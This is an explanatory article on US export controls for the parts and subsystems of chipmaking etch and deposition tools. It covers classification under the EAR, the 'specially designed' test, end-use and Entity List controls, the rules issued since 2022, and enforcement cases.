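# Export controls on parts and components of chipmaking equipment

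## The parts inside an etch or deposition tool, and how US export law works

Export controls require a government permit, called a licence, before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may go to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on commercial goods, including those that also have military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, BIS has used the EAR to hold back China's production of the most advanced chips, which it regards as useful for weapons design, military artificial intelligence and mass surveillance. Its first rule for this purpose, BIS (2022), covered advanced chips, supercomputers and certain complete chipmaking machines, along with some goods that would help China build such machines itself. Later rules restrict more of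 the parts inside the machines.

A chip factory that already owns foreign machines cannot run them for long without spare parts, and a Chinese company that wants to build its own machines has to get the working units from somewhere. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) accordingly describes controls on chipmaking equipment "and related parts and components" as central to countering China's plans, and refers to Chinese funding for domestic equipment makers. But parts from several countries end up in the same machine. A Japanese machine may contain an American power supply and Swiss valves, and it is far from obvious whether American law should still apply to the power supply once it goes to Japan and then on to China.

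### A wafer's passage through an etch tool

Chipmakers build chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, by laying down films of material and cutting patterns into them. A deposition tool lays down the film. An etch tool removes the material that a protective mask leaves exposed, and most modern etch tools do this with a plasma, a gas energised until it breaks up into ions, electrons and reactive fragments. The largest makers of these tools are Lam Research and Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. They design the chamber and the process but buy many of the working units, or subsystems, from specialists.

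A robot arm brings the wafer in through a vacuum valve, a motor-driven gate that then seals the chamber. The Swiss company VAT leads the market for these valves. The wafer sits on a chuck, a ceramic plate that grips it by electrostatic attraction and draws off heat. The main independent chuck makers are Japanese, including Shinko Electric and NGK Insulators. Pumps from firms such as Ebara in Japan and Pfeiffer Vacuum in Germany hold the chamber at roughly a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. A second valve between the chamber and the pump, often also made by VAT, opens and closes slightly to keep that pressure steady.

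Each gas enters through its own flow controller, which measures the flow and continually adjusts a small internal valve to keep the mixture in the proportions the recipe calls for. Horiba of Japan and MKS of the United States are leading suppliers. A radio-frequency generator then converts mains electricity into a current that ignites and sustains the plasma, commonly alternating 13.56 million times a second. The best-known makers of these generators are Advanced Energy and MKS, both American, and Trumpf of Germany competes with them.

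A matching network, a box of adjustable capacitors and coils, connects the generator to the chamber. The generator is designed for a load of 50 ohms, but a plasma may present a load of only a few ohms, which shifts as the etch proceeds. Without the network, a purely resistive load of 5 ohms would reflect about two-thirds of the power back towards the generator. The network retunes itself so that nearly all the power goes into the plasma. Comet, of Switzerland, is a leading maker, and the American generator companies sell their own. Often a second generator powers the chuck, which pulls ions straight down onto the wafer and gives the trenches vertical walls. The pumps carry off the waste gas, the gate opens, and the robot takes the wafer away.

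A plasma deposition tool uses much the same subsystems, but its gases deposit a solid film instead of etching one away. Some deposition tools use only heat and need no generator. In both etch and plasma deposition tools, the flow controllers, generators, matching networks and motorised valves have their own circuit boards with chips on them. These chips are worth little compared with the rest of the machine, but since December 2024 a chip inside a part has been one of the grounds on which US law can apply to a foreign-made tool.

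### From jurisdiction to licence

An exporter has to settle several questions about a shipment, and the order matters because an early answer can make later questions irrelevant. The order comes from BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, a part of the regulations that guides readers through the rest.

The first question under US export law is whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has authority over it. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists five ways this can happen. The item may be in the United States, even if only in transit between two foreign countries. It may be of US origin, wherever in the world it is. It may be a foreign product with controlled US content, usually above a set share of its value (the de minimis rule). The last two ways fall under the foreign direct product rules, which cover certain foreign goods made directly from specified technology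 or software, and certain goods made by a foreign plant when the plant or a major component of it derives from such technology or software.

BIS generally does not regulate goods that fall outside all five. But a US person (a citizen, a permanent resident, an American company, or anyone in the United States) may need permission to help with a shipment even when the goods are entirely foreign.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. BIS stresses this distinction, and newcomers often miss it. Many American goods go abroad every day without a licence. Being subject to the EAR only means that the exporter has to work out whether the export needs one.

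Companies have nonetheless paid large penalties for getting this first answer wrong. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes how Applied Materials moved the assembly and testing of some partly US-made equipment to South Korea after the US blacklisted a customer. Its compliance staff reasoned that the work in Korea had made the equipment a Korean product. They took this test from import law, which uses it to decide a product's country of origin, but the EAR contains no such test, and BIS treated the equipment as American throughout. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the transactions and the most the statute allows. The mistake by Bosch, the German engineering group, concerned the category at the other end of the list. Two of its German subsidiaries made sensors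 and automotive software in plants with major components derived from US technology, and Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates were the end users. Bosch's penalty, in June 2026, was about $36 million.

Once an item is subject to the EAR, the exporter classifies it. Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 3B001, an entry for certain chipmaking equipment, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for equipment that makes or tests things. Items with no entry on the list are classified as EAR99. Exporters may classify items themselves or ask BIS to do it, but an exporter who makes an honest mistake still needs any licence the item requires. It is often hard to tell whether a subsystem has its own entry or falls under another because it is "specially designed" for a listed machine, a phrase with a long legal definition.

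The exporter then checks the ECCN against the destination. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and a country chart shows which reasons trigger a licence requirement for each country. For the more sensitive chipmaking tools, a separate BIS provision, section 742.4, requires a licence for shipments to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The provision applies to exports from the United States and to "reexports", which are shipments of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another.

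Even if an item's classification and destination don't trigger a licence requirement, the buyer's identity may. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that cannot receive items subject to the EAR without a licence. Some entries are marked "Footnote 5", which extends US jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods. BIS can also write directly to a company to say that it now needs a licence to supply a particular customer.

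Exports to a factory can be restricted because of what it makes, even if the factory is on no list. The main provision for chipmaking is section 744.23, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, which depends on what the exporter knows. Under its early-2025 text, if an exporter knows that an item will help make chips at a Chinese factory producing advanced-node chips (logic or memory chips past certain technical thresholds), it generally needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods such as an ordinary bolt from Ohio. The provision is narrower for goods used to build chipmaking equipment in China, where it applies only to items with an entry on the control list.

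If an export requires a licence, a licence exception may still remove that requirement, though BIS warns that exceptions seldom help with restrictions based on the buyer or the use. Otherwise the exporter must apply for a licence, and the outcome depends a good deal on BIS's starting presumption. Under the same early-2025 text of section 744.23, BIS presumes denial for China and for companies headquartered there. It presumes approval when the end user is headquartered in the United States or a friendly country in Country Groups A:5 or A:6, provided that no Chinese company holds a majority stake in it. BIS can therefore treat applications for the same spare part quite differently for two factories in the same Chinese city if one is Chinese-owned and the other Korean-owned.

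Some licence applications are reviewed case by case. One ground for this review is directly relevant to subsystems, namely that a foreign-made item does the same job and is not covered by the section's licence requirement. An American generator maker could cite a German competitor's product, provided the requirement does not in fact cover that product. This improves the chances of getting a licence but does not guarantee one.

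### The rules since October 2022

BIS created the current controls through a series of rules, each amending the one before. The first four rules below were "interim final rules", which take effect while BIS is still collecting public comments.

| Date | What it did for chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on specified tools, on goods for advanced chipmaking and toolmaking in China, and on support by US persons |
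| October 2023 | More tools on the control list, under ECCNs 3B001 and 3B002, and a definition of "advanced-node" chips |
| April 2024 | Corrections and clarifications to the October 2023 rules |
| December 2024 | Further tool controls, two new foreign direct product rules for equipment, and the Footnote 5 mark |
| September 2025 | The "Affiliates Rule", extending Entity List limits to companies at least half owned by listed ones; suspended since November 2025 |
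| End of 2025 | Three facilities in China lose "validated end-user" status, which had let them receive certain goods without individual licences |
| November 2026 | Suspension of the Affiliates Rule extended to 10 January 2027 |

BIS extended the 2022 controls to Macau in January 2023. It published *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) on 25 October of that year, and most of the rule took effect on 17 November. The December 2024 rule took effect on 2 December, three days before its formal publication, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with most of its changes to the equipment controls.

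Unlike the other rules, the Affiliates Rule has been in force for only a few weeks since it was issued over a year ago. BIS suspended it during trade negotiations with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended for two more months. The rule is not specific to chipmaking, but Applied Materials expected to lose about $600 million of revenue in its 2026 financial year because of it, according to press accounts cited before the suspension by TrendForce (2025), a market research firm.

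The Commerce Department has also recently restricted exports without changing its published rules. In April 2026 it sent letters to Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA and other companies restricting tools and materials for two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, according to Reuters reporting cited in TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026). Such letters bind the companies that receive them but impose no new duty on a Japanese competitor that receives none, which is one reason American toolmakers dislike them.

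A rule on subsystems has been expected since July 2025, when the Trump administration promised in its AI Action Plan to close loopholes in the existing controls on them. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS intended to carry out the plan's export measures by the end of September 2026, together with the formal repeal of an earlier rule on AI chips. BIS repealed that rule on 19 November, in a new rule about remote access to advanced chips. The main changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concern data centres, chip designers and the export of chips, not chipmaking equipment or its parts.

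### A hypothetical Japanese etch tool

A hypothetical sale shows how these rules apply to a single machine. A Japanese toolmaker builds a plasma etch tool in Japan and sells it to a chip factory in China for $5 million. The toolmaker buys the following subsystems from other companies, and all of them have circuit boards with chips.

| Subsystem | Where made | Value | Share of the tool's price |
|---|---|---|---|
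| Generators and matching networks | United States | $300,000 | 6% |
| Gas flow controllers | United States | $100,000 | 2% |
| Vacuum valves | Switzerland | $150,000 | 3% |

The American parts come to $400,000, or 8 per cent of the tool's price. In this simplified example, the rest of the tool contains no US-made parts or software.

The legal position differs from one shipment to the next. When the American supplier sends a generator to Japan, it is exporting a US-origin item, which is subject to the EAR. When the Japanese toolmaker sends the finished tool to China, it is shipping a foreign-made product, which is subject to the EAR only under the de minimis rule or a foreign direct product rule. If the generator burns out two years later, the factory may order a replacement from the toolmaker's stock in Japan. That replacement ships by itself as a US-origin item, so it is subject to the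 EAR even if the tool never was. A replacement valve sent straight from Switzerland is foreign-made, so it is subject to the EAR only if one of the rules on foreign-made goods applies.

US export law can treat the same $5 million sale differently depending on the tool's ECCN, whether the Chinese factory makes advanced-node chips or only older ones, and whether the factory is on the Entity List, with or without a Footnote 5 designation. The origin of the chips on the circuit boards, including those inside the Swiss valves, can also matter.

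## When a part is itself a controlled item

When the Chinese factory orders a new generator for its Japanese etch tool, the generator ships alone and needs its own ECCN, whereas a part already installed in a finished machine is generally covered by the machine's classification. The control list may describe the part directly, by features such as its material, size or accuracy. If it doesn't, the part may still come under the entry for a listed machine because it is "specially designed" for that machine. If neither applies, the part is EAR99.

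The part's classification determines whether it needs a licence for China, whoever the buyer is. It also affects whether the end-use restriction on toolmaking in China applies, since that restriction covers only items with an entry on the control list. Finally, it affects how much of a foreign tool counts as controlled US content.

### Parts with entries of their own

Some parts of an etch tool were on the control list long before BIS began restricting advanced chipmaking, because they are also useful for making nuclear or chemical weapons. One is the gauge that measures chamber pressure. In the usual type, a capacitance manometer, the gas bends a thin diaphragm and an electrode senses the movement. Gas centrifuges for enriching uranium need the same kind of gauge. ECCN 2B230 therefore covers these gauges, under the name "pressure transducers", if they meet certain conditions on materials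 and accuracy. BIS requires a licence to send the covered gauges to China.

Exports of MKS pressure transducers led to a criminal case in 2012. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012), agents arrested Qiang Hu, the sales manager of MKS's Shanghai office, at a hotel in Massachusetts. Prosecutors alleged that from 2007 Hu and others sent thousands of the transducers, worth millions of dollars, to unauthorised users in China. The group allegedly used licences issued to genuine MKS customers but delivered the goods to someone else, and obtained other licences in the name of a front company. MKS was not a target of the investigation. Export Law Blog's *PRC Citizen Arrested For Manometer Exports* (2012) pointed out that the case was unusual because the shipments did have licences, though allegedly for other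 users.

In a later case, the Department of Justice (2014) described a scheme that moved hundreds of MKS transducers through China to Iranian buyers. A Chinese man was eventually convicted over it. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran* mentions a photograph of Iran's then president standing next to MKS transducers on centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. The photograph can't show how those transducers got there, but it shows that they are used in nuclear enrichment.

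Some valves also have their own entries. ECCN 2A226, another nuclear entry, covers a valve only if it is at least 5 millimetres in nominal size, has a bellows seal, and is wholly made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys. The last condition excludes plain stainless-steel valves. ECCN 2B350, a chemical-weapons entry, covers valves wider than about a centimetre if every surface that touches the chemicals is made of a corrosion-resistant material such as tantalum, a fluoropolymer or a high-nickel alloy. It could apply to some valves in an etch tool, because several of the gases are corrosive.

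ECCN 2B231 covers large vacuum pumps. Base's *ECCN 2B231*, a page on a website that republishes the control list, gives conditions including an inlet at least 380 millimetres across and a pumping speed of at least 15 cubic metres per second. The pumps on etch chambers usually pump only a few cubic metres per second.

A part that meets one of these descriptions is controlled even if its intended use is innocent. A pressure gauge that fits 2B230 needs a licence for China even if the buyer wants it for freeze-drying fruit.

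Valves and pumps that stricter entries don't cover often fall under ECCN 2B999, which is for industrial goods "not elsewhere specified". Florida International University's *List of ECCNs Subject to Part 744 Regulations* reproduces the entry, which includes stainless-steel valves, industrial pumps for motors of five horsepower or more, and valves, flanges and gaskets "specially designed" for high vacuum. The Department of Energy warns its staff that such entries are catch-alls, so the goods in them are never classified as EAR99. An American vacuum valve may therefore have an ECCN even though its classification doesn't trigger a licence requirement for China.

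### What the chipmaking entries cover

Six entries cover most chipmaking equipment, and they treat parts differently.

| ECCN | Machines | Parts covered if "specially designed" | Reasons for control | Licence for China on classification alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B001 | Specified manufacturing tools, including advanced etch and deposition tools | Components and accessories | National security, regional stability, anti-terrorism | Yes |
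| 3B002 | Specified test and inspection tools | Components and accessories | National security, regional stability, anti-terrorism | Yes |
| 3B991 | Other manufacturing tools, mostly older types | Parts, components and accessories | Anti-terrorism only | No |
| 3B992 | Other test and inspection tools | Parts, components and accessories | Anti-terrorism only | No |
| 3B993 | Tools useful for both advanced-node and older chips | None in December 2024; components and accessories since added | Regional stability, anti-terrorism | No, but may need one for certain buyers and uses |
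| 3B994 | Certain ion implanters and measuring tools | None in December 2024; a "specially designed" clause since added | Regional stability, anti-terrorism | No, but may need one for certain buyers and uses |

The "anti-terrorism" controls here mostly restrict exports to countries the United States regards as sponsors of terrorism. China isn't one of them, and BIS's country chart has no mark for it in the anti-terrorism column. An American company can therefore ship a part classified under 3B991 to a Chinese factory without a licence, unless the factory's identity or the chips it makes trigger another requirement.

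In December 2024 BIS moved seven types of equipment from 3B001 to the new 3B993, including tools that etch very deep, narrow holes, and added other types to the new entry. It said these machines can help make advanced-node chips but also have legitimate uses in older production, so they did not warrant a licence requirement for all of China. As first published, the headings of 3B993 and 3B994 covered only the machines. In a 2026 copy of the control list published by Base, the heading of 3B993 also covers "specially designed" components and accessories, and similar wording has appeared in 3B994.

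BIS classifies etch tools largely by the subsystems they contain. Under one paragraph of 3B001, a dry etch tool that cuts straight down into the wafer is listed if it has a radio-frequency source with a pulsed output, a gas valve that switches in under 300 milliseconds, and a chuck with at least twenty separately controlled heating or cooling elements. Under 3B993, a similar tool is listed if its valve switches in under 500 milliseconds and its chuck has at least ten elements. Many older plasma etch tools fall under 3B991. That entry covers an automated tool that processes one wafer at a time if, for example, it can etch at a pressure of 26.66 pascals or less, which is easy to meet because etch chambers commonly run at around 1 pascal.

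A pulsed generator can help to put an etch tool in 3B001, because pulsed power is one of several features that identify the machine. The generator itself comes under the entry only if it is a component "specially designed" for a listed machine.

### The "specially designed" test

The EAR definition of "specially designed", in force since October 2013, is much more mechanical than the phrase's ordinary meaning, which suggests that an engineer had one particular machine in mind. BIS calls the definition's two halves "catch" and "release".

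An item is caught if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or functions described in the relevant entry. This part of the test is mainly for whole machines and materials. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a garage door opener, whose signal could in principle set off an explosive charge. The opener is not "specially designed" for that purpose because its short range and simple coding are not what make a detonator effective.

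The catch for parts, components, accessories, attachments and software is much wider. It covers any that are "for use in or with" an item described on the control list. A part that goes into a listed machine meets this test even if it also goes into a hundred other machines. On its own, the test would cover almost everything inside an etch tool, so whether a part is caught depends mostly on the six releases. A part needs to meet only one of them to be released.

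1. The US government has already ruled that the part is not "specially designed". For a ruling under the EAR, the Commerce, Defense and State Departments must all agree.
2. The part is a fastener, washer, spacer, insulator, grommet, bushing, spring, wire or solder.
3. The part is the same as, or equivalent to, one used in a machine that is or was in production and that is either unlisted or listed only for anti-terrorism reasons.
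4. Its developers knew that it would go into a listed machine and also into one that is unlisted or listed only for anti-terrorism reasons.
5. Its developers intended it for general use, with no particular machine or type of machine in mind.
6. Its developers knew that it would go into machines listed only for anti-terrorism reasons and also into EAR99 machines, or exclusively into EAR99 machines.

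BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) says that exporters can start with the releases if one of them obviously applies. A company classifying a screw, for example, can stop at the second release. BIS does not extend that release to other cheap or simple parts. A rubber seal is not listed, so it needs a different release.

The last three releases depend on what the developers knew when they developed the part, and the company must have documents to prove it, such as early design papers, marketing plans, patent declarations and contracts. A distributor that never had access to these records can't rely on those releases, even if its account of the part's history is true. It may still be able to use the third release, which depends on where the part is used, not why it was designed. I expect the third release to matter most for bought-in subsystems.

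The third release requires the same function and performance, and the same or "equivalent" shape and connections. "Equivalent" means that the maker has changed the part's form only to make it fit. In BIS's example, a civilian aircraft fuel pump reshaped to fit into a military aircraft is equivalent, but not if the company also uses stronger materials so that the pump can work at a higher pressure. A part already in production doesn't return to development if the maker only improves its reliability or cost, but a new model with different basic performance counts as under development until production begins.

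### A generator for two etch tools

Suppose an American company sells one generator model for two Japanese etch tools, both in production. The newer tool meets the 3B001 description, and the older one falls under 3B991. The definition catches the generator because it is a component for use in a 3B001 tool. But the third release takes it out of 3B001 because the same model is also used in the older tool, which is listed only for anti-terrorism reasons.

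The exporter then has to repeat the test for 3B991, which also covers "specially designed" components. To get out of an entry controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, the part must also be used in a machine in production that is EAR99 or falls under a different anti-terrorism entry. If the generator is used only in the two etch tools, it stays in 3B991. If it also powers an EAR99 industrial machine in production, it becomes EAR99. Neither classification by itself requires a licence for China, though the difference can matter if the buyer is a Chinese toolmaker.

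The toolmaker may want a different version of the generator for its newer tool. A new mounting bracket or a relocated connector would not change its classification. But if the American company adds faster pulsing or higher power, and sells that version only for the 3B001 tool, the third release no longer applies. Unless the company has development records that support another release, the new version is a 3B001 component and needs a licence for China, even if it looks almost identical to the original in a catalogue.

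The third release also has no minimum sales share, so a company could sell nearly all its generators for advanced tools and still rely on their actual use in one older model. BIS confirms that a component developed for a more tightly controlled item can qualify later, once it is used in a suitable machine in production. One reasonable argument for this is that controlling a part for one customer would be odd when another can buy the same part inside an unrestricted machine. A test based on actual use is also easier to apply than one based on an engineer's intentions. The drawback is that the classification rules do little to restrict a subsystem that suppliers sell across several generations of tools, even if the advanced tools can't run without it.

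A part can also lose its release without changing, if BIS reclassifies the machines that use it. Some etch tools that BIS added to 3B993 in December 2024 would previously have fallen under 3B991, where their use of a generator could release it from 3B001. Because 3B993 is also controlled for regional stability, use in those tools no longer releases the generator. A supplier that had relied on one of them would have to find another qualifying machine or another release.

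### Chamber parts for one advanced tool

A part with only one use is much less likely to escape control under this test. An example is an electrostatic chuck with twenty separately controlled heating elements, which a supplier developed for a single 3B001 etch tool and sells for nothing else. The chuck is a component for use in a listed tool and provides one of the features that put the tool in 3B001. It is not one of the minor items in the second release, no older machine uses it, and its design records indicate that it was designed for one tool. Unless the government rules otherwise, the chuck is a 3B001 component. Exporting a US-made replacement to China would generally require a licence, even for a factory that makes only older chips.

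A solid silicon ring that sits around the wafer in the same chamber is a harder case. Under the EAR, the ring is a "part", a single piece that can't normally be taken apart without ruining it, rather than a "component", which is an assembly. The headings of 3B001 and 3B002 cover components and accessories but omit parts, while 3B991 and 3B992 include all three. On a literal reading, a ring made only for the advanced tool is outside 3B001. It is also outside 3B991, which covers parts for older machines, so it would be EAR99 unless another entry covers it.

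If the same ring also fitted an older tool in 3B991 and had no other use, it would be a 3B991 part, so it would have an ECCN because of the less advanced tool. This follows from the wording of the headings, but a cautious exporter might well ask BIS for a formal classification before relying on it. The list also has some express exclusions. For example, 3B991 does not cover quartz furnace tubes, furnace liners or crucibles "specially designed" for the processing equipment in that entry.

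### Classifications that makers publish

Suppliers often publish ECCNs so that their customers can complete shipping papers. Brooks Instrument, an American maker of flow controllers and gauges, publishes an unusually detailed list, *Compliance & Trade Information*, last updated in May 2024. It classifies all the listed mass flow controllers, including the GF100 and GF120 series, as EAR99, along with the company's pressure controllers and needle valves. Most of the company's capacitance manometers are 2B230. Classifications differ even within one family of vacuum gauges, where the BVT100 series is EAR99 and the BVT200 series is 2B230.

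MKS Instruments' *Export Notice* puts certain Baratron manometers in ECCN 2B230 and some MultiGas analysers in 2B351, an entry for toxic gas monitoring. The notice gives no ECCN for the company's radio-frequency generators, but it lists only some of the products that need licences, so the omission doesn't establish that the generators are EAR99. A newer version just gives an e-mail address and a telephone number for classification questions.

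These self-classifications do not bind BIS, and Brooks warns customers that its list, which predates the December 2024 rule, may be out of date. Still, if the $100,000 of flow controllers in the hypothetical Japanese tool were models like those from Brooks, they would be EAR99. A much cheaper pressure gauge in the same gas system could need a licence for China because of its possible use in a uranium centrifuge. To classify the $300,000 of generators and matching networks, the exporter would need to know which other machines use the same models.

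## Controls on what a part is for and who is buying it

An American generator's classification as EAR99 or under 3B991 doesn't by itself trigger a licence requirement for China, but the generator may still need a licence because of what the buyer will do with it or who the buyer is. Section 744.23 covers uses, with separate provisions for parts that help build chipmaking machines and parts that help run them in a chip factory. The Entity List covers buyers and applies even to EAR99 goods.

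The restrictions on use depend on what the exporter knows or has reason to know. BIS told companies in 2023 that getting a signed statement from the customer is good practice but isn't enough on its own, because the exporter has to weigh everything it learns in the normal course of business. Deliberately avoiding finding out is itself a violation.

### Parts for building machines in China

In October 2022, section 744.23 required a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even an EAR99 one, if the exporter knew the item would help develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China, or parts and components for that equipment. The equipment could fall under any of six ECCNs, including 3B991 and 3B992, which mostly cover older machines. An American company therefore needed a licence to sell a Chinese toolmaker ordinary screws for building older etch tools.

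BIS received 43 comments on the October 2022 rule, and many commenters called this provision too broad. One company relied on sending parts, software and technical knowledge to China for the production of crystal pullers, the machines that grow silicon for wafers. It said that it had paused all its exports and that its supply-chain staff had no work. Another company, which sold EAR99 goods, argued that even if BIS granted the licences, waiting for them would take away its advantage of fast delivery. BIS replied that companies can apply before they have an order and that a licence generally lasts four years. But it agreed that the provision was "overbroad" and has since rewritten it three times.

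| Version | US items that may need a licence | What the items help to make | Whose plant counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 | Equipment, parts and components in 3B001, 3B002, 3B090, 3B611, 3B991 or 3B992 | Any plant in China (and in Macau from January 2023) |
| October 2023 | Only items on the control list | "Front-end" equipment, components, assemblies and accessories in the same ECCNs, except 3B090, which BIS abolished; most masks exempt | Any plant in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country |
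| April 2024 | Only items on the control list | Much the same, with a new paragraph on indirect supply | As before; for indirect supply, companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country |
| December 2024 | Only items on the control list | "Front-end" limit removed; 3B903, 3B993 and 3B994 added | As in April 2024 |

The 2023 exemption of EAR99 items mattered most to suppliers of subsystems. BIS said that the narrower provision would still cover the parts of greatest concern. This is doubtful for flow controllers. An etch tool can't run without them, but they may be EAR99, as Brooks Instrument's listed models are. Since November 2023 this provision has not barred an American company from selling EAR99 flow controllers to a Chinese toolmaker, even for its most advanced machine.

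BIS made two other concessions in 2023. It limited the provision to front-end equipment, which works on the wafer itself, so machines that only test or package finished chips were exempt. It also exempted the production of masks, the patterned plates that chipmakers use to print circuits, because masks don't help to build machines. The mask exemption survives in a slightly narrower form, but the December 2024 rule removed the front-end limit. BIS removed it so that exporters wouldn't have to argue about which machines counted as front-end, and because it worried that Chinese companies would buy goods supposedly for building test machines and divert them to front-end machines in the same ECCN.

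The December 2024 rule also extended the provision to the production of machines in three more ECCNs. One of these, 3B903, covers certain electron microscopes for examining chips. Adding another, 3B993, prevented an accidental loosening of the controls. The same rule moved seven types of equipment from 3B001 to 3B993, and without the addition, American companies could have begun supplying Chinese toolmakers with listed parts for building that equipment.

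Commenters also asked BIS to leave out the older machines in 3B991 and 3B992. A Chinese factory that makes only older chips can generally buy a complete American 3B991 etch tool without a licence, but a Chinese toolmaker needs a licence to buy an American 3B991 generator for a similar tool of its own. One commenter called this inconsistent. BIS replied that the difference follows from the provision's purpose, which is to stop China from developing its own toolmaking industry. If Chinese toolmakers could supply substitutes for the restricted foreign machines, the limits on advanced chip factories would no longer work. BIS added that some tools are useful for both older and advanced chips, and it invited companies to name any that are useful only for older ones.

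BIS's reasoning is coherent, but it only works if Chinese toolmakers can't easily get equivalent parts elsewhere. One commenter said that machines in 3B991 and 3B992, and the goods needed to produce them, were already widely available in China, and that US allies were very unlikely to adopt the same restriction. BIS did not dispute that the goods were available, and replied only that it gives priority to coordinating controls with other governments. Many other commenters warned that foreign companies would "design out" American parts to avoid US rules, so American suppliers would lose business without China losing access. In response, BIS made its licensing policy more lenient where a foreign product does the same job. In October 2023 it announced a presumption of approval for such cases, though the early-2025 text provides only for case-by-case review.

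Since 2023 the provision has referred to the production of equipment, components, assemblies and accessories, but no longer to the production of "parts", such as the silicon ring around a wafer. Read literally, it may allow an American company to send a listed item to a Chinese workshop that makes only silicon rings. But if the workshop makes the rings for a Chinese toolmaker, the item arguably still helps to produce a tool, so an exporter would be unwise to rely on the omission of "parts" without asking BIS.

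For direct shipments to China, the owner of the plant doesn't affect whether the exporter needs a licence. One passage in BIS's 2023 explanation suggested otherwise by describing the provision as covering companies both headquartered and located in China, but BIS's early-2025 text contains no such limit. Ownership does affect how BIS reviews the application. BIS presumes denial for a Chinese company and approval for most companies from the United States and its partners.

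### Parts that go into a foreign assembly first

An American generator can also reach a Chinese toolmaker as part of another product. For example, an American company might sell a 3B991 generator to a Japanese company, which combines it with a matching network and sells the finished power unit to a toolmaker in China. The American company would have exported only to Japan, and the Japanese power unit may not be subject to the EAR.

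The October 2022 text didn't mention this situation. One commenter noted that other provisions of the EAR expressly cover items "incorporated into" something else, and asked whether the American company in a similar case would need a licence for its own sale. BIS said it would if the item was on the control list and the company knew at the time that the item would ultimately help to produce one of the specified machines in China. BIS considered it irrelevant that the intermediate product was outside US jurisdiction.

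The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave this answer only in its explanation of the October 2023 rule, not in the regulation itself. In April 2024 it added a paragraph on indirect supply, in a rule it described as correcting errors and making clarifications. The new paragraph led to further questions about how it applied to early and intermediate stages of production, and BIS simplified it in December 2024. The provision now expressly covers an item on the control list even if another company first builds it into a foreign product, whether or not that product is itself subject to the EAR.

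The paragraph on indirect supply applies only if the company doing the development or production, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in China or another D:5 country. But it sets no condition on where the work takes place. An American company could therefore need a licence to send a listed generator to Malaysia if it knows that a Chinese toolmaker will use the generator to build etch tools there.

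In the Japanese example, the licence requirement applies to the American company's sale to Japan. Whether the Japanese company also needs a US licence to send its power unit to China often depends on the de minimis rule. But BIS says that if the American company needed a licence for its sale and didn't have one, a later seller can't use the de minimis rule to justify passing on the item.

These controls depend heavily on how much a supplier knows about its customers' customers. An American company that works with a Japanese assembler to design a generator for a named Chinese toolmaker clearly has the necessary knowledge. One that sells standard generators to a Japanese distributor for its general stock may not, but it still has to follow up any warning signs, which BIS lists as "red flags". One of those BIS added in December 2024 is an order from a distributor for equipment that the supplier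 would normally customise or install for the end user.

### Parts for chip factories

Chip factories need parts to keep their existing machines running, and BIS deliberately kept these parts out of the toolmaking provision. BIS explained that it avoided the word "incorporation" in the October 2023 text so that the provision wouldn't cover replacement parts for finished machines. A machine counts as unfinished until it completes qualification, the testing that shows it is ready for use. An American supplier may therefore need a licence under the provision for a generator going into a Chinese etch tool that engineers are still qualifying. The provision doesn't apply to a replacement for that generator once the tool is in volume production.

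For replacement parts, what matters is the kind of chips the factory makes. The EAR counts three kinds as advanced-node chips:

- logic chips that use non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon, or a production process of 16/14 nanometres or less
- NAND memory chips, the kind used for storage, with at least 128 layers
- DRAM chips, the working memory of computers, with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

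Before December 2024, the DRAM threshold was a "half-pitch" of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch measures how closely the lines on a chip are spaced. BIS replaced this threshold because factories could fit much more memory on a chip by using more compact cells or stacking them in layers, without bringing the lines closer together. BIS said it wanted to prevent future workarounds, not to change which factories the restrictions already affected.

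If an exporter knows that a factory makes advanced-node chips, it needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR that will help to develop or produce chips there. If it knows that the factory makes only older chips, this provision requires no licence. If it doesn't know which kind the factory makes, it needs a licence for items in product groups B to E of Category 3, the electronics part of the control list. In that last case, a generator in 3B991 would need a licence, but an EAR99 generator or a vacuum valve in 2B999 would not.

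This rule for uncertain cases is hard on distributors. Suppose a distributor supplies 3B991 parts to several Chinese factories and knows that some of the factories make older chips, but can't track where every part ends up. BIS says the distributor needs a licence for all the parts except those it can show won't be used to develop or produce chips in China. BIS acknowledges that this is difficult for exporters, and expects Chinese factories that are open about what they make to have less trouble getting supplies.

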